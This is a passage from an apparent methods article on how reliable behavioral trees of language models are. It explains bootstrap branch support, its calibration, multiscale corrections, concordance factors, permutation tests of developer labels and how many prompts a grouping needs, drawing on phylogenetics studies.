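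Even for the first claim, support is not the probability that a group is real, because that probability also depends on how many of the groups under study are real. Suppose researchers examine 100 possible groups, 50 of them real. Real groups reach 70% support on nine questionnaires out of ten. The others are exactly tied with a rival group in the pool, so they reach 70% by luck on three questionnaires out of ten. On average, 45 real groups and 15 others reach 70%, so 75% of the groups that reach it are real. If only ten of the 100 groups are real, an average of nine real groups and 27 others reach 70%, so only 25% of the groups that reach it are real.

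### The 70% rule

Felsenstein proposed treating support of 95% or more as statistically significant. The lower threshold of 70% comes from Hillis and Bull (1993), *An Empirical-Test of Bootstrapping as a Method for Assessing Confidence*. They needed cases in which the true tree was known, so they simulated evolution on a computer and used lineages that researchers had split in the laboratory. They compared a group's support with how often a new set of characters gave the same group and with how often the group was correct.

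Hillis and Bull found that support was a very imprecise guide to whether a new sample of data would produce the same group, except when support was near 0% or 100%. As an estimate of the probability that a group was correct, support was usually too low. Under the conditions they considered typical, groups with at least 70% support were correct at least 95% of the time.

According to Soltis and Soltis, many biologists adopted the threshold without the conditions it depends on. It applies only when the lineages change at equal rates, the tree is symmetric, and no more than 20% of the characters change between one branching point and the next. When these conditions are not met, support values of 50% or more may overstate accuracy.

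A behavioral tree is unlikely to meet the conditions for the 70% rule. A heavily fine-tuned model may have changed much more than its siblings, and one developer may have ten models in the table while another has two. Hillis and Bull also looked for the tree with the fewest changes, which is a different method from average linkage or neighbor joining. The rule therefore has no established meaning for language models.

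Felsenstein and Kishino (1993), in *Is there something wrong with the bootstrap on phylogenies?*, replied that the apparent bias was not specific to the bootstrap. According to Soltis and Soltis, Felsenstein and Kishino reproduced it in a simple case without any resampling. For example, suppose we measure a single quantity, a group's lead over its rival, and the true lead is one standard error. The group then comes out ahead on 84% of questionnaires, but the measured lead varies between questionnaires, and the confidence computed from it averages only 76%. For a true lead of two standard errors, the figures are 98% and 92%. In both cases the average confidence is below the success rate, even though the calculation is correct.

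Felsenstein and Kishino suggested a cautious reading, in which a support of P means that the risk of accepting a group that isn't there is 1 − P. For the pair in the example, that risk is 30%. *Lecture 25* (2005), from a course on computational evolutionary biology, explains that 95% support means, roughly, that a group missing from the true tree would get this much support 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a group is correct 95% of the time. The lecture adds that the rough reading isn't quite right either, because it ignores the shape of the boundary between one tree and another.

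Simulations can show how far support values are from the share of groups that are correct. In *A machine-learning-based alternative to phylogenetic bootstrap*, Ecker, Huchon and colleagues (2024) simulated 6,000 sets of DNA sequences along trees from real studies and tested several methods on 30% of them. Standard bootstrap values above 50% were slightly too low, and the average error over the whole range was 1.7 percentage points. A popular fast approximation gave values that were too high throughout the range, with an average error of 4.3 points. The transfer bootstrap was off by 5.9 points, as expected, because it gives credit for groups that are nearly right.

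These results come from data that fit the tree-building program's assumptions. Measuring how well support is calibrated for language models would require a similar study on simulated answer tables.

### Straight and curved boundaries

Efron, Halloran and Holmes (1996), in *Bootstrap confidence levels for phylogenetic trees*, explained why support can be too high in some cases and too low in others. They pictured each possible data set as a point in a space divided into regions, one for each tree. The question is how confident we can be that the truth lies in the same region as the observed data.

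In the simplest illustration, the observed point is 1.5 standard errors from the nearest boundary of its region. If the boundary is a straight line, 93.3% of bootstrap replicates stay in the region, and a conventional hypothesis test gives the same confidence. Now suppose the region on the other side is a disk of radius 3 whose nearest point is still 1.5 standard errors away. A disk takes up less room than a half-plane, so more replicates miss it and support rises to 94.9%. The test measures how often a true point on the edge of the disk would produce data at least this far outside it. That happens more often than with a straight boundary, so the confidence falls to 91.4%.

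To convert one value into the other, let $\tilde z = \Phi^{-1}(\text{support})$, where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. Then find the point on the boundary nearest to the observed data and bootstrap from there. If the boundary is straight, half of these new replicates fall on each side. If a share $q$ falls inside the group's region, the correction is

$$z_0 = \Phi^{-1}(q), \qquad \hat z \approx \tilde z - 2z_0, \qquad \text{corrected value} = \Phi(\hat z)$$

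Efron and colleagues applied a slightly more elaborate version to a tree of 11 malaria parasites. Two species formed a group in 193 of 200 replicates, or 96.5%, and the correction lowered this to 94.2%. They advised at least 1,000 replicates at each of the two levels, because the correction is small and random error can easily exceed it.

They also partly defended reading support as a probability. If every possible mix of data patterns was equally plausible beforehand, support is close to the probability that the group is real, given the data. They noted reasons to be skeptical of this argument, and people who study developer groupings rarely start by considering every mix equally plausible.

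The correction matters more in large trees. Soltis and Soltis describe an analysis by Sanderson and Wojciechowski in which conventional support for a group fell from 92% in a random sample of 16 species to 67% with all 140, while the corrected values stayed near 95%. A group of models from one developer with 67% support in a tree of 140 models may therefore be as secure as one with 92% in a small tree.

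### The multiscale bootstrap

Finding the nearest boundary point is hard for a real tree. In 2002, Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed a way around this, the multiscale bootstrap, which infers the shape of the boundary from how support changes with the number of items drawn. If the table has n items and each replicate draws rn of them, the support BP(r) approximately follows

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{BP}(r)) = d\sqrt{r} + \frac{z_0}{\sqrt{r}}$$

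The distance from the data to the boundary in standard errors is d, and $z_0$ measures the boundary's curvature, as before. Drawing more items makes the replicates cluster more tightly around the observed data, so distance matters more and curvature less. After fitting d and $z_0$, the researcher computes the corrected value as $\Phi(d - z_0)$. This agrees with the formula of Efron and colleagues, because at r = 1 the fitted $\tilde z$ is $d + z_0$.

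In the three-model example, a normal approximation with partial credit for ties gives these values:

| Items drawn | r | Support | Φ⁻¹(support) | Φ⁻¹(support) × √r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.86 | 1.06 | 1.50 |

The exact support for 100 items is 0.73. By the formula, the last column should be linear in r, with slope d and intercept $z_0$. The best fit is d = 0.838 and $z_0$ = −0.175, so the corrected value is Φ(1.013) ≈ 0.84. This corrected value is higher than the support because the pair has two rivals, and replicates can leave its region on either side.

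The formula assumes a smooth boundary, but the regions for the three possible pairs meet at a corner. A simple one-sided test of whether B1 stands alone more often than A2, the closest rival, gives 0.80. The multiscale value of 0.84 is therefore slightly too high, though both values are well below 0.95.

The R package pvclust, which Ryota Suzuki and Shimodaira published in 2006, computes corrected bootstrap support for hierarchical clustering. By default it uses average linkage and resamples the n items at ten sample sizes, from 0.5n to 1.4n, with 1,000 replicates at each size. It reports the ordinary support as BP and the corrected value as AU, for "approximately unbiased". It clusters the columns of a table, so models must be in columns and items in rows. Its default distance is based on correlation, so researchers who want to use the share of items on which models differ must supply that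 distance themselves. They also need their own code to resample related items as blocks, because the package draws rows individually.

### Groups chosen after seeing the tree

Both the support and the corrected value are meant for a group that the researcher picked before looking at the data. Suppose three models are equally far apart in the pool of items. A pair that the researcher named in advance will reach 70% support on about 12% of questionnaires. But average linkage always draws some pair, and the pair it draws will reach 70% on about 36% of questionnaires, because any of the three pairs could be the one drawn. The drawn pair's support will average about 64%.

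When researchers look through many groups and report the best one, its support may be due to chance. Soltis and Soltis warn that about one group in 20 will pass a 95% test by chance. Confidence that several groups are all correct is also lower than confidence in each one. If two groups each have 95% support, the confidence that both are correct may be only 90%.

Each model's developer is known before anyone collects answers, so grouping models by developer avoids the problem of choosing groups after seeing the results, as long as researchers report the support for every developer in the table. They lose this advantage if they discuss only the developer with the highest support, or if they exclude a misplaced model from its family after seeing the tree. If they notice a group in the tree, such as "the cautious models", they need to test it on items that they did not use to find it.

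### Stable groups with the wrong explanation

Susko (2007) states in *Using minimum bootstrap support for splits to construct confidence regions for trees* that high support suggests a group is present, provided that the method of estimating the tree is unbiased. The bootstrap can't test for this bias because it applies the same method to every replicate.

Suppose A1, A2 and B1 would each stand alone on 10% of the items if they ran under the same conditions. However, the first developer's service adds a hidden system prompt, a set of standing instructions, to every query. This makes A1 and A2 depart from B1 together on another 2% of the items, so B1 now stands alone on 12%. The support for grouping A1 with A2 will typically be about 52% with 100 items, 85% with 1,000 and over 99.9% with 10,000. More items reduce the random error but don't remove the 2% difference caused by the prompt. The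 resulting tree accurately describes the two services, but it would be a mistake to attribute the grouping to how the developer trained its models.

Several other features could have the same effect:

| Shared feature | How it could group models | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The same instructions shift many answers in the same direction | Use a common system prompt, or models that researchers can run themselves |
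| Answer length | Long answers contain more of the content that the distance measures | Ask for a fixed length, or cut all answers to the same number of words |
| Refusal style | Stock phrases make refusals look alike whatever the question | Build the tree again without the items that any model refused |
| Model size | Small models make similar mistakes, and a developer may have entered only small ones | Add small models from other developers |
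| Text encoder | The program that turns answers into vectors may respond to layout or tone | Build the tree again with a second encoder |

Each check changes something that the item bootstrap keeps fixed. If a developer's models separate after researchers cut all answers to the same length, length at least partly explained the group. If they stay together, other explanations are still possible. Refusal style and answer length can also result from a developer's training, so whether they count as errors depends on the claim. They can support a claim that a developer's models share a manner of writing, but not a claim that the models share values.

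Biologists have run into the same overconfidence with large genetic data sets. In *Robust and Efficient Confidence Limits for Phylogenomic Inference of Organismal Relationships*, Sharma and Kumar (2025) reanalyzed 1,245 genes from 37 rodent species, about 1.2 million DNA positions. Every group in the tree had at least 95% support, including four that other analyses had failed to support. They then drew 100 small random subsets of the positions and bootstrapped each one, sampling with replacement until each replicate was as long as the full data set. For one of those four groups, about 44% of the subsets gave support of 95% or more, but over 30% gave 5% or less.

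Sharma and Kumar propose reporting the average over the subsets, which they call net bootstrap support. In a tree of carnivorous plants, this measure lowered support for one group from 100% to 46%. Earlier work had shown that the group depended on two of 1,237 genes, which the original researchers had probably included by mistake. Sharma and Kumar also tried a double bootstrap, which resamples each replicate again to correct the bias of the ordinary method. Support stayed at 95% or more for all the disputed groups except one, which fell to 90%. Correcting this bias therefore did little to account for conflict within the data.

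Low net support doesn't prove that the data conflict. With 10,000 items in the same proportions as the three-model example, ordinary support for A1 and A2 would be practically 100%. A random subset of 200 items would favor the pair about 86% of the time, and after refilling to 10,000 items most subsets would give a value near 0% or 100%. Net support would therefore be about 86%, even though no topic behaves differently from any other. Sharma and Kumar compared the disputed rodent groups with neighboring groups that also had short branches, and the subsets agreed on the neighboring groups. A shortage of data in each subset is therefore a less likely explanation for the rodent result, but anyone who uses the method on language models would need a similar comparison.

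### Concordance factors

Bootstrap support combines two things, how strongly the items favor a group and how many items there are. A concordance factor measures only the first. It is the share of informative items that favor the group. For three models and yes/no items, an item is informative if one model stands alone, and it favors A1 and A2 if that model is B1:

$$\mathrm{CF} = \frac{n_B}{n_B+n_2+n_1} = \frac{13}{13+9+8} \approx 43\%$$

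The two rival pairs get 30% and 27%, and a set of items with no preference would give each pair a third. If a researcher adds items in the same proportions, the concordance factor stays where it is while support climbs toward 100%:

| Items | B1 alone | A2 alone | A1 alone | Concordance factor | Bootstrap support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 9 | 8 | 43% | 70% |
| 400 | 52 | 36 | 32 | 43% | 94% |
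| 1,000 | 130 | 90 | 80 | 43% | over 99% |

With 1,000 items, the pair is almost certain to recur on another questionnaire of the same kind, yet 57% of the informative items favor a different pair. A report should give this percentage alongside the support value, because a reader who sees only "over 99%" may think that the first developer's models nearly always agree with each other and differ from B1.

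The concordance factor has its own sampling error. With 30 informative items, the standard error is about nine percentage points, so 43% is only about one standard error above a third.

For a larger group in a rooted tree, researchers can take two of the developer's models and one outsider, compute the factor, and average over all such triples. In an unrooted tree, they need two models from each side of the branch, and only items that split the four models two against two are informative.

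In *IQ-TREE 3*, a paper on a widely used tree-building program, Wong, Ly-Trong and colleagues (2026) distinguish a site concordance factor, which uses single DNA positions, from a gene concordance factor, which uses whole genes. They advise users to examine these factors when the data may not all share one tree. They also warn that similarities that don't come from common ancestry can distort the original site factor, as can the choice of species.

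Topics can take the place of genes in concordance factors. In the jackknife section's example with five topics, only the often-refused requests give a tree that clearly pairs A1 with A2, so the topic concordance factor is one in five. The item factor is 8 out of 10 on those requests and 5 out of 20 on everything else. The overall figure of 43% averages strong evidence for the pair from one topic with slight evidence against it from the other four taken together. Concordance factors can show where topics disagree, but not why. A shared system prompt that affects all topics equally will raise the factor in all of them.

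### Testing the developer labels

A researcher may only want to know whether models from the same developer tend to be more alike than models from different ones. That is a weaker claim than a developer grouping, and a permutation test can check it without a tree:

1. Compute the mean distance between models from different developers, minus the mean distance between models from the same developer.
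2. Shuffle the developer labels among the models, keeping the number of models per developer, and compute the difference again.
3. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the original one, counting the original labels as one of the shuffles.

The labels can pass this test even if no developer's models form a group. Suppose three developers each have two large models and one small one, with these distances:

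| Pair of models | Distance |
|---|---|
| Two large models, same developer | 0.10 |
| Two small models | 0.15 |
| A large and a small model, same developer | 0.25 |
| Any other pair | 0.30 |

The mean distance is 0.20 between models from the same developer and about 0.28 between models from different developers. There are 280 ways to divide nine models into three sets of three, and none of the others gives as large a difference, so p = 1/280, or about 0.004. Average linkage nevertheless merges the three small models with each other before any of them joins another model from its own developer. As a result, no developer's three models form a group in the tree, and with enough items the support for each such group would be close to zero. *One Token Is Enough* found a similar pattern in real models. Their nearest neighbors often came from the same family, but the clusters hardly matched the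 families.

Developer groupings can also have high support without a low p-value. With two developers and two models from each, there are only three ways to pair the four models, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/3 even if both groupings have 100% support.

The result of a permutation test depends on which shuffles it allows. If developers differ in the sizes of their models, researchers can restrict the shuffles to models of similar size. In the example, this leaves 90 arrangements and gives p = 1/90, so size doesn't explain why the siblings are alike. If a developer has entered several near-identical versions of one model, each shuffle should keep them together under one label, because otherwise each version counts as separate evidence of a family resemblance. Like high support, a low p-value doesn't identify the cause of the resemblance. A hidden system prompt that makes a developer's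 models answer alike will also produce a low p-value.

The labels must also come from outside the answers. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) clustered 1,253 test tasks by which of 18 models failed them. To check that the clusters were real, Saban shuffled each model's results across tasks 1,000 times and measured how well the original clusters fit the shuffled data. On a scale from −1 to 1, the fit was 0.14 for the real data and averaged −0.085 for the shuffled data, and no shuffle reached 0.14. But the clusters had been fitted to the real data. New clusters fitted to each shuffled dataset would probably have scored higher than −0.085. Saban kept the original clusters because rerunning the algorithm 1,000 times would have taken too much computation.

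Clusters that researchers cut from their own tree depend on the answers used to build it, so a test of those clusters is flawed unless the researchers rebuild the tree and cut it again after every shuffle. A test of developer names doesn't have this flaw, because the names don't depend on the answers.

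## How many items a developer grouping needs before it stops flipping

In the three-model example, support for pairing A1 with A2 rises from 70% to 94% if the questionnaire grows from 100 items to 400 in the same proportions. Other groups may need a different number of items, even in the same tree, because the number depends on how far a group is ahead of the closest alternative grouping and how much that lead varies from item to item. *StereoTales* (2026), for example, built an average-linkage tree of ten languages from 236 harmful stereotypes, recording for each stereotype the languages in which at least one model expressed it. French, Italian and Dutch formed a group in 81.2% of 1,000 bootstrap replicates, but Spanish and Portuguese did so in only 40.5%.

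### The lead over the closest rival

The closest rival of the pair A1–A2 is A1–B1, which average linkage merges first if A2 stands alone on more items than B1. Score an item 1 if B1 stands alone on it, −1 if A2 does, and 0 otherwise. If $p_B$ and $p_2$ are the shares of such items in the pool behind the questionnaire, the mean score is the gap $g = p_B - p_2$, and the variance of the scores is $\sigma^2 = p_B + p_2 - g^2$. The total over n independent items has a mean of $ng$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, so it is positive with a probability of about $\Phi(g\sqrt{n}/\sigma)$. Let z be the value for which Φ(z) is the desired probability. Setting $g\sqrt{n}/\sigma$ equal to z and solving for n gives

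$$n = \frac{z^2\sigma^2}{g^2}$$

For a probability of 95%, z is 1.645. With shares of 13% and 9%, the gap is 0.04 and the variance is 0.2184, so the pair needs about 2.706 × 0.2184/0.0016 ≈ 370 items. With shares of 11% and 9%, the gap is only 0.02, and the pair needs about 1,350 items.

All the item counts in this section are approximate. They ignore ties, which would raise 370 to about 395 if they counted against the pair. They also assume independent items, so researchers with related prompts have to multiply them by the design effect, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) advises for benchmarks built from a few templates. Finally, they cover only the closest rival, but the pair also has to beat A2–B1, which is why its support at 400 items is 94%. Reaching 95% against both rivals takes about 430 items.

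The inverse-square relationship also holds for trees of species. *Hands-on introduction to sequence-length requirements in phylogenetics* (Roch, 2018) studies three species whose two-state characters change at random along the branches. Its method picks the two species that match most often. Halving the length of the inner branch, which produces the gap, roughly quadruples the data the method needs. Roch also shows that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, so a small gap requires more items whatever tree algorithm is used.

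Formulas that guarantee success require more data. Roch's guarantee relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the range of the scores but not their variance. For the three-model example, this inequality requires nearly 4,000 items, about nine times the estimate from the normal approximation. *Should we build single-cell lineage trees from gene expression data?* estimates that even an "easy" set of three cells requires hundreds of independent traits.

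### The chance of observing high support

With 370 items, the pair beats its closest rival on 95% of questionnaires, but a researcher has only an even chance of observing 95% support against that rival. Support reaches 95% only when the measured lead is at least 1.645 standard errors. That is also the expected lead with 370 items, so half of all questionnaires fall short. Raising the chance to 80% requires an expected lead 0.84 standard errors larger, which takes about 840 items.

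| B1 alone | A2 alone | Items to beat the rival 95% of the time | Items for an 80% chance of observing 95% support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 9% | 110 | 250 |
| 13% | 9% | 370 | 840 |
| 11% | 9% | 1,350 | 3,100 |
| 10% | 9% | 5,100 | 11,700 |
| 5% | 1% | 100 | 230 |
| 30% | 26% | 940 | 2,200 |

The last figure in the fourth row, which has a one-point gap, is more than the 10,000 prompts that Qiao and colleagues gave their models. The last two rows have the same four-point gap as the second row but different variances. A four-point lead is harder to detect when many items separate the models in conflicting ways.

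Researchers can't determine from a small pilot study which row applies to them. With 100 items, the measured gap of four points has a standard error of 4.7 points. If the true gap were one standard error larger, about 75 items would be enough. If it were one standard error smaller, A1 and B1 would be the closer pair, and no number of items would make the developer's pair stable.

### Close pairs, deep branches and extra models

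The pairing of two versions of one model usually becomes stable after few items. Suppose that we compare A1, a near-copy of A1, and A2, and that A2 is the odd one out on 15% of items while A1 and the copy are each the odd one out on 1%. The formula then gives about 20 items for pairing A1 with its copy, compared with 370 for pairing A1 with A2.

A deep branch, which separates a whole family from the others, usually needs more items. Its models may each have gone through separate fine-tuning, which leaves fewer items on which they all agree and adds items on which one of them differs. This shrinks the gap and increases the variance. In Roch's model, the amount of data needed increases exponentially with the depth of the branch. Average linkage averages over many pairs of models, but this only partly reduces the noise because all the pairs answered the same items. One unstable member can also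 break up the group, as F6 did in the consensus example.

The similarity that makes models from the same family easy to group also makes them hard to tell apart. In *READER*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which of 100 models had written a set of responses. They fed each response to a separate model and used that model's internal states as a fingerprint. With 100 responses per decision, four versions of their method each made between 19 and 26 errors in 500 decisions, and every error confused two models from the same family.

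Adding models adds rivals, which can raise the number of items needed. If ten rivals are each four points behind, the chance that at least one of them wins can be far above 5% with 370 items. About 900 items keep that chance below 5% even in the worst case, where no two rivals ever win on the same questionnaire. With 100 such rivals, about 1,480 items are enough. The number of items needed therefore grows slowly with the number of rivals, as long as the new ones are no closer than the old ones. Adding a single model that reduces the gap to two points raises the number almost as much as having those 100 rivals.

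Adding one member to a tree can also reverse a result. Philippe, Chenuil and Adoutte (1994), in *Can the Cambrian explosion be inferred through molecular phylogeny?*, describe an earlier tree in which all animals formed one group with 60% support. Adding one species split them into two groups, also with 60% support. An item count that was enough for a tree of 20 models may therefore be too small for a tree of 21.

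### Prompts and completions in PhyloLM

Before building their trees, Yax and colleagues tested how many prompts they needed. Because the test was expensive, they ran it only on OpenAI's five smallest models: ada, babbage, text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and babbage-002. They tried between 16 and 256 prompts, with 8 to 128 completions per prompt. For each combination, they drew eight independent sets of prompts and computed a table of similarities from each set.

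Yax and colleagues' first measure was how much the similarity of two models varied across the eight sets, averaged over the table. It fell clearly as they added prompts, while adding completions had almost no effect. That fits their design, since each set contained different prompts and only more prompts could average out the differences between the sets.

Similarities with low variability can still be wrong, because with few completions per prompt, the randomness in the answers biases them downward. Two copies of a model have a true similarity of 1. If their random completions of each prompt match 30% of the time, the estimate over many prompts settles near 0.77 with 8 completions per prompt, 0.93 with 32 and 0.98 with 128. Adding more prompts only brings the estimate closer to the biased value.

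To detect the bias, Yax and colleagues computed a reference table from 2,048 other prompts with 128 completions each, and measured how far the smaller tables were from it. The number of completions strongly affected this distance. For each number of completions, adding prompts helped up to a point, then made little difference. They chose 128 prompts and 32 completions as a compromise between precision and cost. Prompts made from programming problems led to the same choice, although their tables kept improving slightly with more prompts.

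At the chosen setting, the similarities varied by about 0.04 between prompt sets. Yax and colleagues argue that any difference visible in their color-coded tables is therefore significant, but a tree can depend on differences too small to see. If the noise falls with the square root of the number of prompts, halving it to 0.02 would take about 512 prompts.

The experiment measured how stable the similarities were and didn't count how often any group appeared. It couldn't have tested a developer grouping, because all five models came from OpenAI. It supports 128 prompts as a reasonable number for estimating similarities, but it doesn't show that the families in the larger trees would reappear with another 128 prompts.

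Liu and colleagues ran a similar check on 100 models. They divided 500 prompts into five sets of 100 and compared the distances from each set with those from all 500. The rank correlations ranged from 0.940 to 0.994. Part of that agreement is automatic, because each set is a fifth of the full set. A grouping can also still flip when the correlation is high, because a correlation over all 4,950 pairs of models hardly changes when two nearly equal distances swap ranks.

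### Support curves

A support curve shows a group's branch support at different numbers of items. Philippe and colleagues drew such curves for 55 animal species, using a method that they had developed with others. They chose 13 sample sizes from 25 to 600 DNA positions and drew 200 random subsets of each size. From each of the 2,600 subsets they built a neighbor-joining tree and bootstrapped it 1,000 times. Average support roughly followed the curve

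$$\mathrm{BP}(x) = 100\,(1-e^{-bx})$$

where x is the number of variable positions and b is larger for groups that settle sooner. Support reaches 95% when x is about 3/b.

Support for vertebrates rose to near 100% with a small part of the data, while arthropods needed nearly all of it to get that high. Support values from the full data alone would have made the two groups look almost equally secure. Two other large groups had 75% and 69% support from the 708 variable positions available. Based on the fitted curves, they would need about 1,300 and 2,100 positions, respectively, to reach 95%.

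In such curves, average support is lower than the probability of recovering a group. In the three-model example with 370 items, the pair beats its closest rival on 95% of questionnaires, but its average support against that rival is about 88%. The average reaches 95% at about 740 items.

Some researchers skip the bootstrap and count how many subsets give the same tree as the full data. *Analysis of 142 genes resolves the rapid diversification of the rice genus* did this with 500 random gene sets at each size, using sizes of 20, 40 and up to 120 genes. Agreement rises with subset size partly because larger subsets overlap more. As with the jackknife, subsets of m out of n items vary only as much as fresh sets of m/(1 − m/n) items would. A subset of 80 items out of 100 therefore varies like 400 fresh items, and 120 of the 142 rice genes vary like about 775. The largest size worth plotting is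 half the pool, because subsets of that size already vary as little as fresh questionnaires of the full length. Bootstrapping within each subset avoids the artificial rise in agreement caused by overlap.

The same problem affects benchmark studies. *DiffSpot* (2026) ranked 13 models on 3,900 pairs of web pages and repeated the ranking on random subsets. With only 390 pairs, the top model stayed first in at least 99.5% of subsets. For agreement on the full ranking, the lower end of the 95% interval passed 0.95 only at 3,120 pairs. Each subset of that size contains 80% of the benchmark, so a fresh set of 3,120 pairs would probably agree less. Still, the results show that a claim about one model can settle with far fewer pairs than a claim about all of them.

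An average over many comparisons can hide the ones that need more items to stabilize. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) used models in place of human participants to compare methods of explaining AI decisions. Random samples of 100 responses preserved 93.4% of the pairwise orderings on average, and samples of 300 preserved 96.7%. But Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemma 3 27B needed many more responses than the other models for a reliable ranking. A support curve should therefore show each developer's group as a separate line.

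A ranking also takes more items to settle when few of them separate the models. *CompanionBench* (2026) found that its overall ranking of companion chatbots settled at about 200 items, but the ranking for one skill, challenging the user when appropriate, needed at least 300 because few conversations called for it. In the formula for n, if half as many items separate the models but the proportions among those items stay the same, the gap and the variance both fall by about half, so the group needs about twice as many items.

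Two recent studies come closer to testing groups. *AlgoTrace* (2025) plotted the adjusted Rand index against the number of responses and found that clusters agreed closely from five responses on, but it clustered a model's internal states rather than different models. *ChaosProbe* (2026) compared four models and counted how often 200 resamples of 80 prompts recovered the expected same-family pairs. However, it did not vary the number of prompts, and it compared models by their vector representations of the input rather than by their answers.

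For a real study of developer groupings, researchers could proceed as follows:

1. List the groups to test, which should include every developer with at least two models in the table.
2. Divide the items at random into two halves that share no questions, keeping related prompts together.
3. Within each half, choose increasing subset sizes, such as 50, 100, 200 and 400 items.
4. At each size, draw 200 subsets, using the same items for all models.
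5. Bootstrap each subset and record the support for every group on the list.
6. Plot the average support and its spread against the number of items, with one line per group and half.

If the two halves of the items give similar curves for a group, its support doesn't depend much on which half the researchers used. If one curve rises and the other falls, the group is still flipping, even if its support from all the items together is high. Researchers can also build a tree from each half, cut both trees into the same number of clusters and compute the adjusted Rand index between the two sets of clusters. The index gives a single measure of overall agreement, but researchers still need the separate curves to judge each group.

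### Groups that never settle

More items help a developer grouping only if it has more support than its rivals in the full pool. Suppose B1 stands alone on 9% of the pool's items, which supports grouping A1 with A2, and A2 stands alone on 11%, which supports grouping A1 with B1. With 100 items, A1–A2 beats A1–B1 on about a third of questionnaires. With 1,350 items, it does so on only 5%. The developer's models sometimes group together in this case because the questionnaire is short.

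An exact tie is worse, because adding items makes neither result more likely. At any number of items, each pair wins on half of the questionnaires, and its support is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. The two curves keep crossing as researchers add items.

A rising curve doesn't rule out either case. Philippe and colleagues compared two incompatible groupings. One put flatworms outside all animals with a true body cavity, and the other put them inside that group, next to the branch that includes insects and molluscs. The curves for both groupings rose with the number of positions and, when extrapolated, reached 95% at about 2,600. They concluded that a curve can rise by chance because of which positions and species are in the data.

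Researchers should plot each developer grouping alongside its closest competing grouping. If they extend the curve beyond the available items, they should treat the result as a rough estimate of how many items the grouping would need if the proportions stayed the same. Testing whether the proportions do stay the same requires new items.

Even two disjoint halves come from the same pool of prompts, so comparing them doesn't test whether a grouping holds on other kinds of prompts. When Liu and colleagues repeated their analysis with 100 mathematics prompts, many family neighborhoods remained, but several that mixed families rearranged. A group that is stable on general prompts may therefore need a separate test on mathematics, which adding more general prompts cannot replace.

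### Stopping rules

Researchers who add items until a group reaches 95% support will eventually find support for groups that don't exist. If a group is tied with one rival in the pool, a single check gives it at least 95% support about 5% of the time. If researchers check after each of five equal batches of items, the chance of reaching 95% at least once is about 13%, and it keeps growing with each further check.

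Adding items until a behavioral tree stops changing has a different weakness, because the tree could settle when the item generator starts to repeat itself. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) proposes this kind of rule for scores based on cases that language models write. It notes that new cases tend to resemble earlier ones, so each addition changes the scores less, and that agreement among subsets of one pool doesn't show convergence to the wider range of cases a model could write.

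A sound rule sets, before anyone sees a tree, the maximum number of items, when researchers will check and how much support a group needs. The simplest version has one check, after all the items are collected. A stricter version splits the items into two halves that don't overlap and requires at least 95% support in each. A group tied with one rival would pass only about once in 400 attempts, but real groups would also fail more often. With 840 items in each half, the pair in the example has an 80% chance of passing in one half against its closest rival, but only a 64% chance of passing in both. Raising the chance of passing in both to 80% takes about 1,140 items per half.

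The rule should also cover groups that don't pass. If a group has support below 5% in both halves, researchers can report that its models don't form a group on this kind of item. If the halves disagree or support stays between 5% and the passing threshold, they should report the group as unresolved and give the number of items at which they stopped.

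## How published trees of language models show or hide weak branches

Four recent papers draw large behavioral trees without the support values that the previous sections describe. Yax and colleagues, *LLM DNA* and *One Token Is Enough* report no branch support in the main text or appendices, and Qiao and colleagues report none in the main text. All four give other evidence of stability, but most of it concerns distances or nearest neighbors rather than branches.

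| Study | Models and items | Distance and tree | Result for families | Evidence of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yax and colleagues | 156 models, 128 prompts with 32 completions each | Genetic distance, neighbor joining | Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom cluster clearly, and several others mix | Second prompt set, known tree of five models |
| *LLM DNA* | 305 models, 600 prompts | Distance between answer vectors, neighbor joining, midpoint root | Models from one family are near each other | Separate prompt sets, random-word prompts, other encoders |
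| Qiao and colleagues | 32 models, 10,000 prompts | Mean distance between answer vectors, average linkage | 21 models have a nearest neighbor from their family, and recent models mix | Other distances, other encoders |
| *One Token Is Enough* | 165 models, ten one-word tasks in four languages, usually 30 answers each | Jensen-Shannon divergence, average linkage | 59.5% have a nearest neighbor from their family, but clusters hardly match families | Cophenetic correlation, split halves of the answers |

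### Families and developers

Yax and colleagues define families by base model, not developer, so a model that another company fine-tuned from Llama counts as Llama. Their table includes 12 TigerBot models from a single developer, eight built on Llama 2 and four on Bloom. A tree that groups these models correctly puts them in two families.

OpenAI's models are spread across Yax and colleagues' tree of text-completion models. The small GPT-3 models are near OPT and Pythia, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 are closer to Falcon, and three later models are near Qwen. In a separate tree of chat models, Anthropic's five Claude models form their own branch and Google's PaLM and Gemini models share one, while OpenAI's models show some similarity to Mistral's. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* found a similar pattern in games, where Anthropic's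 models cluster together but OpenAI's don't.

The single-token data give nearly the opposite result. In *One Token Is Enough*, about 19 of the 21 GPT models have another GPT model as their nearest neighbor, compared with seven of the 12 Claude models. These studies used different models, items and distances, any of which could explain the disagreement. Support values would at least show whether each result was stable when its own items were resampled.

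In Qiao and colleagues' study, the number of models whose nearest neighbor comes from their own family also depends on the distance used. If neighbors were random, about five of the 32 models would have one from their own family. The actual number was 21 when they averaged the distance between answers to the same prompt, 17 when they compressed the prompt-by-prompt differences into a single score, and 14 with the Gromov-Wasserstein discrepancy, which compares how each model's answers are arranged relative to one another. This last measure ignores which prompt an answer belongs to, and they computed it from only 256 prompts, so the drop to 14 has at least two possible causes.

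The tree built from the first distance shows why close nearest neighbors are not enough to make a model family a group. GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 72B split off from all the other models first, so neither the five GPT models nor the five Qwen models can form a group, even if the remaining members of each family are close together. Several later clusters contain models from more than one company. In *CCD-Bench*, Microsoft's Phi-4 joins OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so the OpenAI models can't form a group if that tree contains any others.

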